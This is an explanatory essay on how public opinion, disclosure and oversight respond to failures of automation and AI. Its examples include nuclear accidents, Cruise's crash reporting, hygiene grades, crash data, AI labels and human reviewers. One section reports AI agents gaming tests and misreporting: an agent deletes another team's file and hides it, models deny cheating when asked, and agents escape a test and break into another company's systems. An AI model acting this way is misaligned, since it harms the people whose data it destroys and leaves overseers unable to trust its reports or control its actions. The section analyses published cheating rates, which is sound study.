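The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, even as comfort with robotaxis fell, so drivers do not seem to have turned against automation in general. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion, but it did not test this. To do so, researchers would need to survey the same people shortly before and after an incident, and compare those who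 had heard about it with those who had not. They would also need to ask about regulation, not just willingness to ride.

### How opinion changed after Fukushima

Nuclear accidents offer better evidence because pollsters have asked about nuclear power in many countries for decades. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan and knocked out the backup electricity its reactors needed. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

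Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, the polling group WIN-Gallup asked people for their current view of nuclear energy and the view they had held before the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan. Support for nuclear energy fell from a recalled 51% before the earthquake to 46.5% after it.

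People may misremember their earlier views, and the order of the questions probably made this worse. Respondents first had to say whether they knew about the accident, and then recall what they used to think. Latré and colleagues therefore think the survey is more likely to have overstated the change than understated it.

*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) used polls taken before and after the accident, so it did not rely on people's memories. In 23 countries, support for nuclear power among people with an opinion fell by about 9 or 10 percentage points. This is roughly twice the change that people recalled, which is surprising if memory exaggerated it. But the two studies covered different countries, and this one left out people who answered "don't know" and combined polls that worded their questions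 differently. The safest conclusion is that support fell moderately in most countries.

The fall in support varied widely between countries. In the WIN-Gallup survey, support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, but by only 1 in Colombia, and it did not fall in Spain. Latré and colleagues found larger falls closer to Japan, but this pattern disappeared when they left out China, South Korea and Vietnam. People in those countries may have feared the radiation or been reconsidering their own governments' nuclear plans. Whether a country already produced nuclear energy made no significant difference to the change.

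Opposition to nuclear power in Britain fell between surveys taken before and after the Fukushima accident, while support in Japan collapsed. PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?* reports that the lead researcher, Wouter Poortinga, had expected a larger effect on British opinion. The reactions differed even though, according to Poortinga and colleagues, both countries had been considering an ambitious expansion of nuclear power.

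Bauer and colleagues argue that people interpret a distant accident through their memories of earlier ones. Among the 11 countries with enough data, those that reacted most strongly to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also tended to react most strongly to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84). Italy had the strongest reaction to both, and with so few countries, one can have a large effect on the correlation. If the argument is right, the public response to a future AI accident may depend partly on which earlier failures people remember.

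It is harder to say how long the change lasted. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland a few months before the accident, just after it and half a year later, and concluded that the accident had reduced acceptance. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, compared interviews from 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it, and found that some former supporters had become opponents or undecided. By then the Swiss government had decided to phase out nuclear power, and the debate over that decision may also have changed minds.

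After Chernobyl, support for nuclear power partly recovered in Europe. Worldwide, it rose from the late 1980s into the 2000s, then fell again after 2011. Policy can outlast the shift in opinion that helped produce it. A government that decides to close its reactors while opposition is high may find the decision hard to reverse when support returns.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

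Cruise told journalists about the human driver and the braking but not about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had also failed to show it that part of the video. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, both for how it had reported the crash rather than for the injury. General Motors stopped funding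 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The dragging revealed a fault in how Cruise's software responded after a collision, and the company recalled 950 cars to fix it. The missing information raised a separate concern by giving regulators a reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them, including its safety record. Kasperson and colleagues had listed concealment among the messages that make an event alarming, because people conclude that they can't trust the managers. Doctors had a similar reason to stop using Guidant's heart devices.

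The Cruise case is better evidence about regulators than about the public. The department acted on both concerns at once, so it is unclear whether it would have suspended the permits for the injury alone. AAA also found that a smaller share of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in January 2025 than in January 2023, before the crash. Any rise in fear after the crash had either faded by then or been too small to outweigh other changes.

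### Does one AI failure count against other AI systems?

California treated Waymo's and Cruise's cars as different products, letting Waymo keep its permits when Cruise lost them. Ordinary people may not make this distinction. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in government services, such as decisions about benefits. People generalized more from one AI system's failure to another AI system than from one person's failure to another person.

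Longoni and colleagues found that participants took a failure by one AI system as more informative about the rest because they thought AI systems were more alike than people are. The effect did not come from a general dislike of algorithms.

That belief is sometimes correct. Two agencies that buy the same program also buy the same faults, and regulators had good reason to ground every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A failure is much weaker evidence about a system that another company built from different data. People who use a chatbot or a benefits office often can't tell which case applies, because nobody tells them who made the software. The experiments measured what people expected of other systems, so they did not show that a failure makes people demand tighter regulation of AI as a whole.

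### Failures that drew little reaction

Most reported AI failures don't get even a public acknowledgement. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile from news reports. Only 48, or 5%, included a report tagged as a response, usually from the company that built or used the system. Editors began adding these tags only in 2023, so they probably missed some earlier responses.

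Having a company to blame did not make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. The greatest demand for new laws followed incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. Deepfakes may provoke people because the victim is identifiable and anyone can see what happened to them. The database can't show how people react to silent errors that never reach the news.

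Publicity alone may not be enough to change what the public asks for, as a case from Britain shows. From 1999, Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the people who ran its branches, and some went to prison.

*Computer Weekly* reported on the problem in 2009. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. Newspapers covered these rulings and a public inquiry was under way, but the scandal remained a minor political issue. In the first week of January 2024, the television channel ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. More than a million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an honour. Within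 a week of the last episode, the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims, and Parliament passed it in May.

The drama let viewers follow a few honest people as they lost their savings and reputations, whereas the court's findings on Horizon had filled hundreds of pages. It revealed no new fault in the software. This fits the idea that dramatic stories increase public concern about a risk, although the earlier rulings, the inquiry and years of campaigning had also made it easier for the government to act quickly. The reaction was mainly about justice for the victims, and much less of it concerned how courts and employers should treat evidence from computers.

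Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which left defendants to raise doubts about software they could not inspect. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

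The legal presumption that a computer is working correctly is reasonable for a pocket calculator, since demanding proof each time would waste effort. It works badly for a large system with hidden defects, because the company running the system holds most of the evidence of them. In the Post Office Horizon cases, the presumption in effect required courts to give too little weight to the possibility of a hidden failure.

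### Reaction without a known AI failure

People can also connect AI with failures it did not cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the outages had drawn attention to AI, although the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or that the outages were linked. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

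People had some reason to suspect AI. Organisations have been hurrying to repair security flaws that AI systems found, and hasty repairs can cause outages. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's problem. But an AI attack on a network calls for a different kind of oversight than a mistake engineers make while fixing a flaw that AI found. Someone who sees only a frozen screen can't tell which happened, and people may settle on an explanation before investigators have one. News coverage of the outages also doesn't measure public opinion, so it can't show that demand for AI regulation rose.

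### Why voters seldom reward prevention

If accidents create much of the pressure for oversight, politicians have less to gain from preventing them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending in each county from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

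Voters could behave this way even if they care about prevention. They know the government helped when they receive a relief payment, but they may never learn that preparation kept their house from flooding. Preparation was also a small part of the budget, so many voters may not have known about it.

When oversight of machines prevents an accident, the public may not see the benefit. Suppose an inspector finds a fault in a fleet's braking software and the company repairs it before anyone is hurt. The public sees the delay and the bill for the inspection, but not the crash that was prevented. If the inspector misses the fault and people die, a politician who then orders a recall and backs a new law appears to be protecting the public.

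Healy and Malhotra studied storms and floods, and voters might judge technology regulation differently. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans wanted more AI regulation without waiting for a major accident. But a politician who provides it can't count on their votes, because few of them rank AI among their main concerns and none will see the accidents that regulation prevents.

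## Does telling people about hidden failures help them judge?

Voters rarely reward a politician for preventing an accident they never hear about, so one remedy is to tell the public about hidden failures before they hurt anyone. Disclosure can have three aims: to help people make better choices for themselves, to push manufacturers to fix their products, and to give experts data on problems that no single user could detect. It can fail at one aim and succeed at another. Few passengers will read the US government's data on automated-vehicle crashes, but researchers used it to compare Waymo's taxis with human drivers.

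Specific information about errors can help people make better choices, but a label that only discloses the use of AI mostly makes people trust the work less, whether it is good or bad. The best-known evidence that disclosure pushes makers to improve comes from restaurant hygiene grades, but its main result has not held up. Experts have used disclosed data well, though a count of failures can mislead even them if nobody records how much people used the machine.

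### Why AI labels lower trust

In the 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently had less trust in people or organisations that admitted to using AI than in those that did not mention it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

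Other researchers have found a similar penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of that work, reports an average drop of 6.2%. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for messages that AI had written or helped write. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that AI labels also affected behaviour, reducing engagement with posts on TikTok.

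Results vary more outside these settings. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that labels in advertising sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it, and that the studies it reviews had only American, Dutch and British participants. The penalty may also depend on uncertainty about who wrote what. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes evidence that the penalty appears when people believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human material. If so, it could shrink once people assume that nearly everyone uses AI.

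A label disclosing AI use can lower trust without giving any information about accuracy. In Schilke and Reimann's follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), people who learned of AI use saw the work as less typical of how the job is done, the worker as less committed, and the result as less authentic. The paper gives the example of a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues might feel she had avoided doing her job, even if she picked the right candidates.

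An AI label helps people who reasonably care whether a human did the work. A student, for example, may want a teacher's attention as well as a correct mark. But the label does little to help people avoid errors. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

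If 90 out of 100 labelled stories are true and the label makes 10% of readers stop believing each one, nine readers reject a true story for every one who rejects a false story. The label would do more good if most of the stories were false, but readers who already knew that would have little need for it.

Labels can also discourage honesty. Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. That gives them a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, people would keep more trust on average by hiding their use of AI whenever the chance of exposure was below one half.

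Whether people check may be a better measure than whether they trust, because checking protects them from silent errors. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news stories with no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed account of it. Only the detailed account lowered trust, but both disclosures led people to check sources more often. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss of trust from the one-line label. Still, it suggests that a short label can prompt checking without reducing trust much.

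More specific warnings seem to help people resist manipulation by an AI system. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw these disclosures changed their beliefs less than people who talked to the same chatbot without them. They also rated its advice lower, even after both groups had learned the chatbot's real goal. General trust in AI fell in both groups, so the disclosures cannot be the only reason people became warier of other systems.

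### Error rates and expressions of doubt

A disclosure could give the error rate itself. How well people understand it depends partly on whether they have to calculate anything.

Suppose 1% of patients have a tumour, and a program that reads scans flags 90% of patients with tumours and 5% of patients without them. The chance that a flagged patient has a tumour is hard to work out from these percentages, but easier to work out from natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have a tumour, and the program flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 patients without tumours. So only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged patients, or about 15%, have a tumour.

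*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) found that people solved 16% of such problems when they read percentages and 46% when they read counts. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles and found lower success rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with counts. Counts help, but most people still get the answer wrong, so it would be better to tell patients directly that 9 of every 59 flagged people have a tumour.

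Counts, or natural frequencies, are no easier to understand than percentages when readers have nothing to calculate. For example, "3 in 1,000 answers are wrong" is about as easy to understand as "0.3% of answers are wrong". Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, tested several ways of presenting drug effects and found that people understood simple percentages slightly better than natural frequencies.

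Counts can also distort how large a risk feels. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people judged a cancer more dangerous when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. A company could therefore make the same error rate seem worse or better by choosing the group size. Using the same group size for every product would at least make comparisons fair.

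To work out which answers are wrong, users need the system to express uncertainty about particular answers. Even a perfectly understood error rate doesn't help with this. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them consult answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

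Such phrases work only if the system expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If it hedged every answer, it could lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones, as a general warning can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's ordinary answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own estimate of its chance of being right.

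But a system can also be confident and wrong, and a user who has learned to check only the doubtful answers would miss the error. Knowing that an answer is doubtful also doesn't supply a better one. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people decide when to trust it, but did not by itself improve their final decisions. To improve on the system's answer, people need knowledge that it lacks or another source to consult.

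### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

Disclosure might work even if few people use the information well, because makers may improve their products to avoid looking bad. The standard example is restaurant hygiene. Diners can't see a dirty kitchen and often can't tell which meal made them ill. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display to customers.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grading began, and that their revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the grades had made restaurants cleaner.

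In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in hospital admissions, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, with or without grades. When they repeated the analysis for other Southern California counties, they found the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

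The original estimate of a 20% reduction is therefore not good evidence that disclosure protects health. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but rising scores alone are weak evidence of that, because inspectors can become more generous once a low score costs a restaurant money. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A and that good scores in New York were poor predictors of cleanliness at later inspections, so diners could learn very little from the grades.

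The mistake is easy to repeat with other technologies. Governments often act just after a cluster of accidents, when the number of accidents is likely to fall anyway. A disclosure rule introduced after a bad year for AI failures could appear to work even if it changed nothing. To test whether the rule worked, researchers would need to compare companies or places that had it with similar ones that did not.

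### When mandated disclosure can work

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure usually fails. It does little unless lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people notice, understand and use it. People also receive far more notices than they could read, so each additional one makes any given notice less likely to be read. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that it replaces rules that would protect people better.

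Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) are more optimistic. In *Full Disclosure*, they compared 18 disclosure policies and concluded that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make. People must value the information and receive it in time to act on it. Companies must then notice when customers behave differently, and be able and willing to improve. Restaurant grades were one of their leading examples, because diners see the grade while choosing where to eat and owners notice when customers stay away. Later doubts about whether the grades reduced food poisoning weaken that example, but the conditions still make sense.

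The two books disagree less than their titles suggest, because most of the long notices that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise would not meet these conditions. Many AI disclosures would not meet them either. Someone who has already asked a chatbot a question is not choosing between chatbots, and if they ignore a warning and get a wrong answer, the company may never find out. A hospital buying software to read scans can make better use of disclosure. It compares several products before signing a contract and can employ someone who understands error rates, and the seller knows when it has lost the sale.

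### Crash reports without mileage

Disclosure can also help people who never see it, if experts study the data on their behalf. US regulators wrote their rules on reporting automated-driving crashes mainly to help find defects, and a single detailed report can reveal a defect without any statistics. But the reports are much harder to use for judging how safe the cars are.

Teoh and colleagues started their IIHS study with 1,692 reports of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash, sometimes because two companies had to report it, so they covered only 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving the car manually. That left 736 crashes with usable descriptions. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 80 of these to the police and might have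 reported another 79, together 22% of the 736.

Someone who took all 1,692 original reports as crashes comparable with those in police records would overstate the number of such crashes more than tenfold. The error would also be larger for some companies than for others. Waymo had about 3.5 times as many of the 736 crashes as Cruise (488 to 141), but less than twice as many of the 159 more serious ones (89 to 50).

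Even these counts do not show which company's cars were safer. Carrier Management reports that companies must disclose crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo supplied its driverless mileage. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10 of the more serious crashes. If its cars had driven two million miles, that would be 5 per million miles, which is worse than the human average in the study. If they had driven 20 million, the rate would be 0.5 per million, which is far better than that average.

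Waymo's figures show how much the missing number matters. The table covers its more serious driverless crashes.

| City | Crashes | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 |

Crash counts can be misleading in comparisons between cities or years. Phoenix had the most crashes and Austin the fewest, but Austin had the higher crash rate. Waymo's total rose from 16 crashes in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its cars drove more than four times as far, so its rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

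A rate based on very few crashes can also be misleading. Austin had only two crashes, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure to injury, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty.

In June 2025, regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, so part of any later fall in reports per mile will reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage each month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also say that reading every description by hand, as they did, will become impossible as fleets grow. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* points out that without such data, policymakers will struggle to tell whether the cars are becoming safer.

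Experts may also need information that a company is unwilling to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments of the risks. This access could reveal failures that a public report would leave out, but the public has to trust METR to interpret them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of outside testing and the independence of the testers.

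### What published cheating rates can and cannot tell people

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

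Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the results. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The crash reports lack an exposure figure, but Gray Swan knows how many times it ran each test. These rates may still differ from how often the models cheat on everyday tasks.

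Gray Swan describes the tasks in its test as ordinary, but a test of cheating needs tasks that offer a shortcut, and this one does not measure how often everyday tasks do. Its results therefore cannot establish how often a model cheats in everyday use, though a reader could easily conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most of the work people give it. If one everyday task in 200 offered a similar shortcut, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 3 tasks in 1,000, and GPT-6.2 Astra on about 4 in 100,000. If half of all tasks did, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 31% of them all.

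Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat 0.8% as negligible. Even at a rate of 4 in 100,000, a service that handled a million tasks a day would have 40 cases of cheating daily. An average also may not show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would face a far higher risk than the average suggests. Specialists can look for such patterns in the results Gray Swan publishes for each test environment, but most readers will see only the ranking.

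Small differences in the ranking may mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 after accounting for chance, so its true rate could be almost as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's score or several times higher. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that simple changes in the instructions could also greatly affect how much earlier models cheated. Neither chance nor the instructions could plausibly explain the whole gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

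Readers might also judge a whole company by one model, but Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that rarely cheats may have other weaknesses. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads.

How a headline presents such results can matter as much as the numbers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reported the results under the title *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The title was true, but AISI ran each model 475 times, so even a model that cheated in only 1% of runs would have had a 99% chance of cheating at least once. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the cheating rates, which ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. These can't be compared directly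 with Gray Swan's rates because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differed.

Reports from ordinary users have the same weakness as the crash counts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 41% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and there is no count of the tasks the agents completed without trouble. The collection could exaggerate the problem because people rarely post about an agent that did its job, or understate it because people cannot complain about cheating they did not notice. In AISI's tests, most of the models did not admit to cheating when researchers asked.

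Cheating in tests is still worth worrying about. The claim in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) has some support. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. A high cheating rate can therefore be a reasonable warning sign about how a developer trained a model, though it is a poor estimate of how often that model will cheat its users.

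## Can visible oversight reassure people too much?

Most people rely on signs that someone else has checked a system, such as a safety certificate, a regulator's name or a promise that a human makes the final decision, and will never study a ranking of AI models or a database of crashes themselves. But they usually can't observe the checking any better than the fault. A sign of oversight reassures people too much when it raises their trust by more than the checking reduces the risk.

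Visible oversight reassured people too much about a brand of breast implant and an airliner. It probably also does so when officials review the decisions of algorithms, although few studies have measured both trust and protection.

### Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments that use algorithms to help decide who gets bail or benefits often require a person to review the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such review. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official approve whatever the program recommends. Others stress the official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input.

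Green found that these policies rarely cited evidence that review works and that most research suggested people could not do it reliably. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the official who approved the decision.

The promise of a human reviewer seems to reassure people. In an online experiment in Japan, Aoki (2021) found that people trusted AI more to help prepare nursing-care plans when told that humans would stay involved in the decision. The patients in Longoni's studies were also less wary of medical AI that only advised a doctor. Even a little control may reassure people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting program if they could adjust its forecasts, and the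 size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

Reviewers often fail to catch errors, though. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast scans looked, showing them a suggested rating for each scan that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

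| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Review beats the program alone if the program is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% of the time |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% of the time |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% of the time |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If a program is right 95% of the time, a very experienced radiologist who reviews its ratings would be right in 0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5%, or about 80% of cases. The reviewer would catch almost half of the program's errors, but would also replace many correct ratings with wrong ones. This is a strict measure, because it counts any departure from the exact rating as an error, even one that would not change the patient's treatment. Radiologists might also defer less to a program they knew to be unreliable.

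Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was.

Review can work well when the reviewer has information that the program lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault once made the program show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard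 the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for doubting the score.

An official who sees only the score and an "approve" button has no such advantage. The promise that "a human reviews every decision" may therefore justify a lot of trust in one office and almost none in another, and a member of the public who hears it can't tell which kind of review it describes.

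### Eight visits to an implant factory

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company PIP before sales stopped in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The implants carried the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European safety rules. PIP had approval to fill them with a medical silicone gel, but filled most of them with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

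European governments left pre-sale checks of such implants to approved organisations called notified bodies, and the one responsible for PIP was the German company TÜV Rheinland (GMP Review, 2012). According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records, which could have shown what the company was buying, and never ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

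The eight satisfactory visits were weaker evidence than they looked, because PIP could prepare for every visit in the same way. The eighth therefore added almost nothing to the first. If each visit had instead had an independent 50% chance of exposing the fraud, PIP would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight.

The certificate may also have led other people to check less. The French medicines agency (ANSM, 2020) records that state inspectors found a significant number of problems at PIP in June 2001 but accepted the company's answers, and samples passed their tests. The authorities scheduled no inspections in the following years, while TÜV carried out the regulatory checks. Surgeons and patients also relied on the certificate. In 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors arrived unannounced and found the industrial silicone.

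Even judges disagreed about what TÜV was supposed to check. The first French ruling against it, described in CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, held that a notified body takes on a public duty and that TÜV had not looked closely enough at which gel PIP used. An appeal court later decided that TÜV's job had been to check PIP's quality system, not to test the implants or verify the materials, according to TÜV's account in Clinica (2015). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that further appeals in 2021 also produced very different decisions. A patient could hardly have known that the certificate might cover PIP's quality system but not the gel in her implants.

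The certificate was badly misleading about the gel, but the harm was smaller than many women feared. An English review in 2012 found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

PIP chose its own certifier, an arrangement that gives certifiers a reason not to be too strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this conflict of interest at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported that 7% of readings broke the limit for one air pollutant, while independent checks found 59%. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. There is no evidence that TÜV knowingly overlooked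 PIP's fraud, but the Indian experiment shows why a certificate deserves less trust when the company chose the reviewer.

### What regulators did not know about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected how it handled. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the first crash.

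The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but US law let it delegate part of that work to Boeing employees. Delegation gave the FAA access to people who knew the aircraft well, but they acted for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

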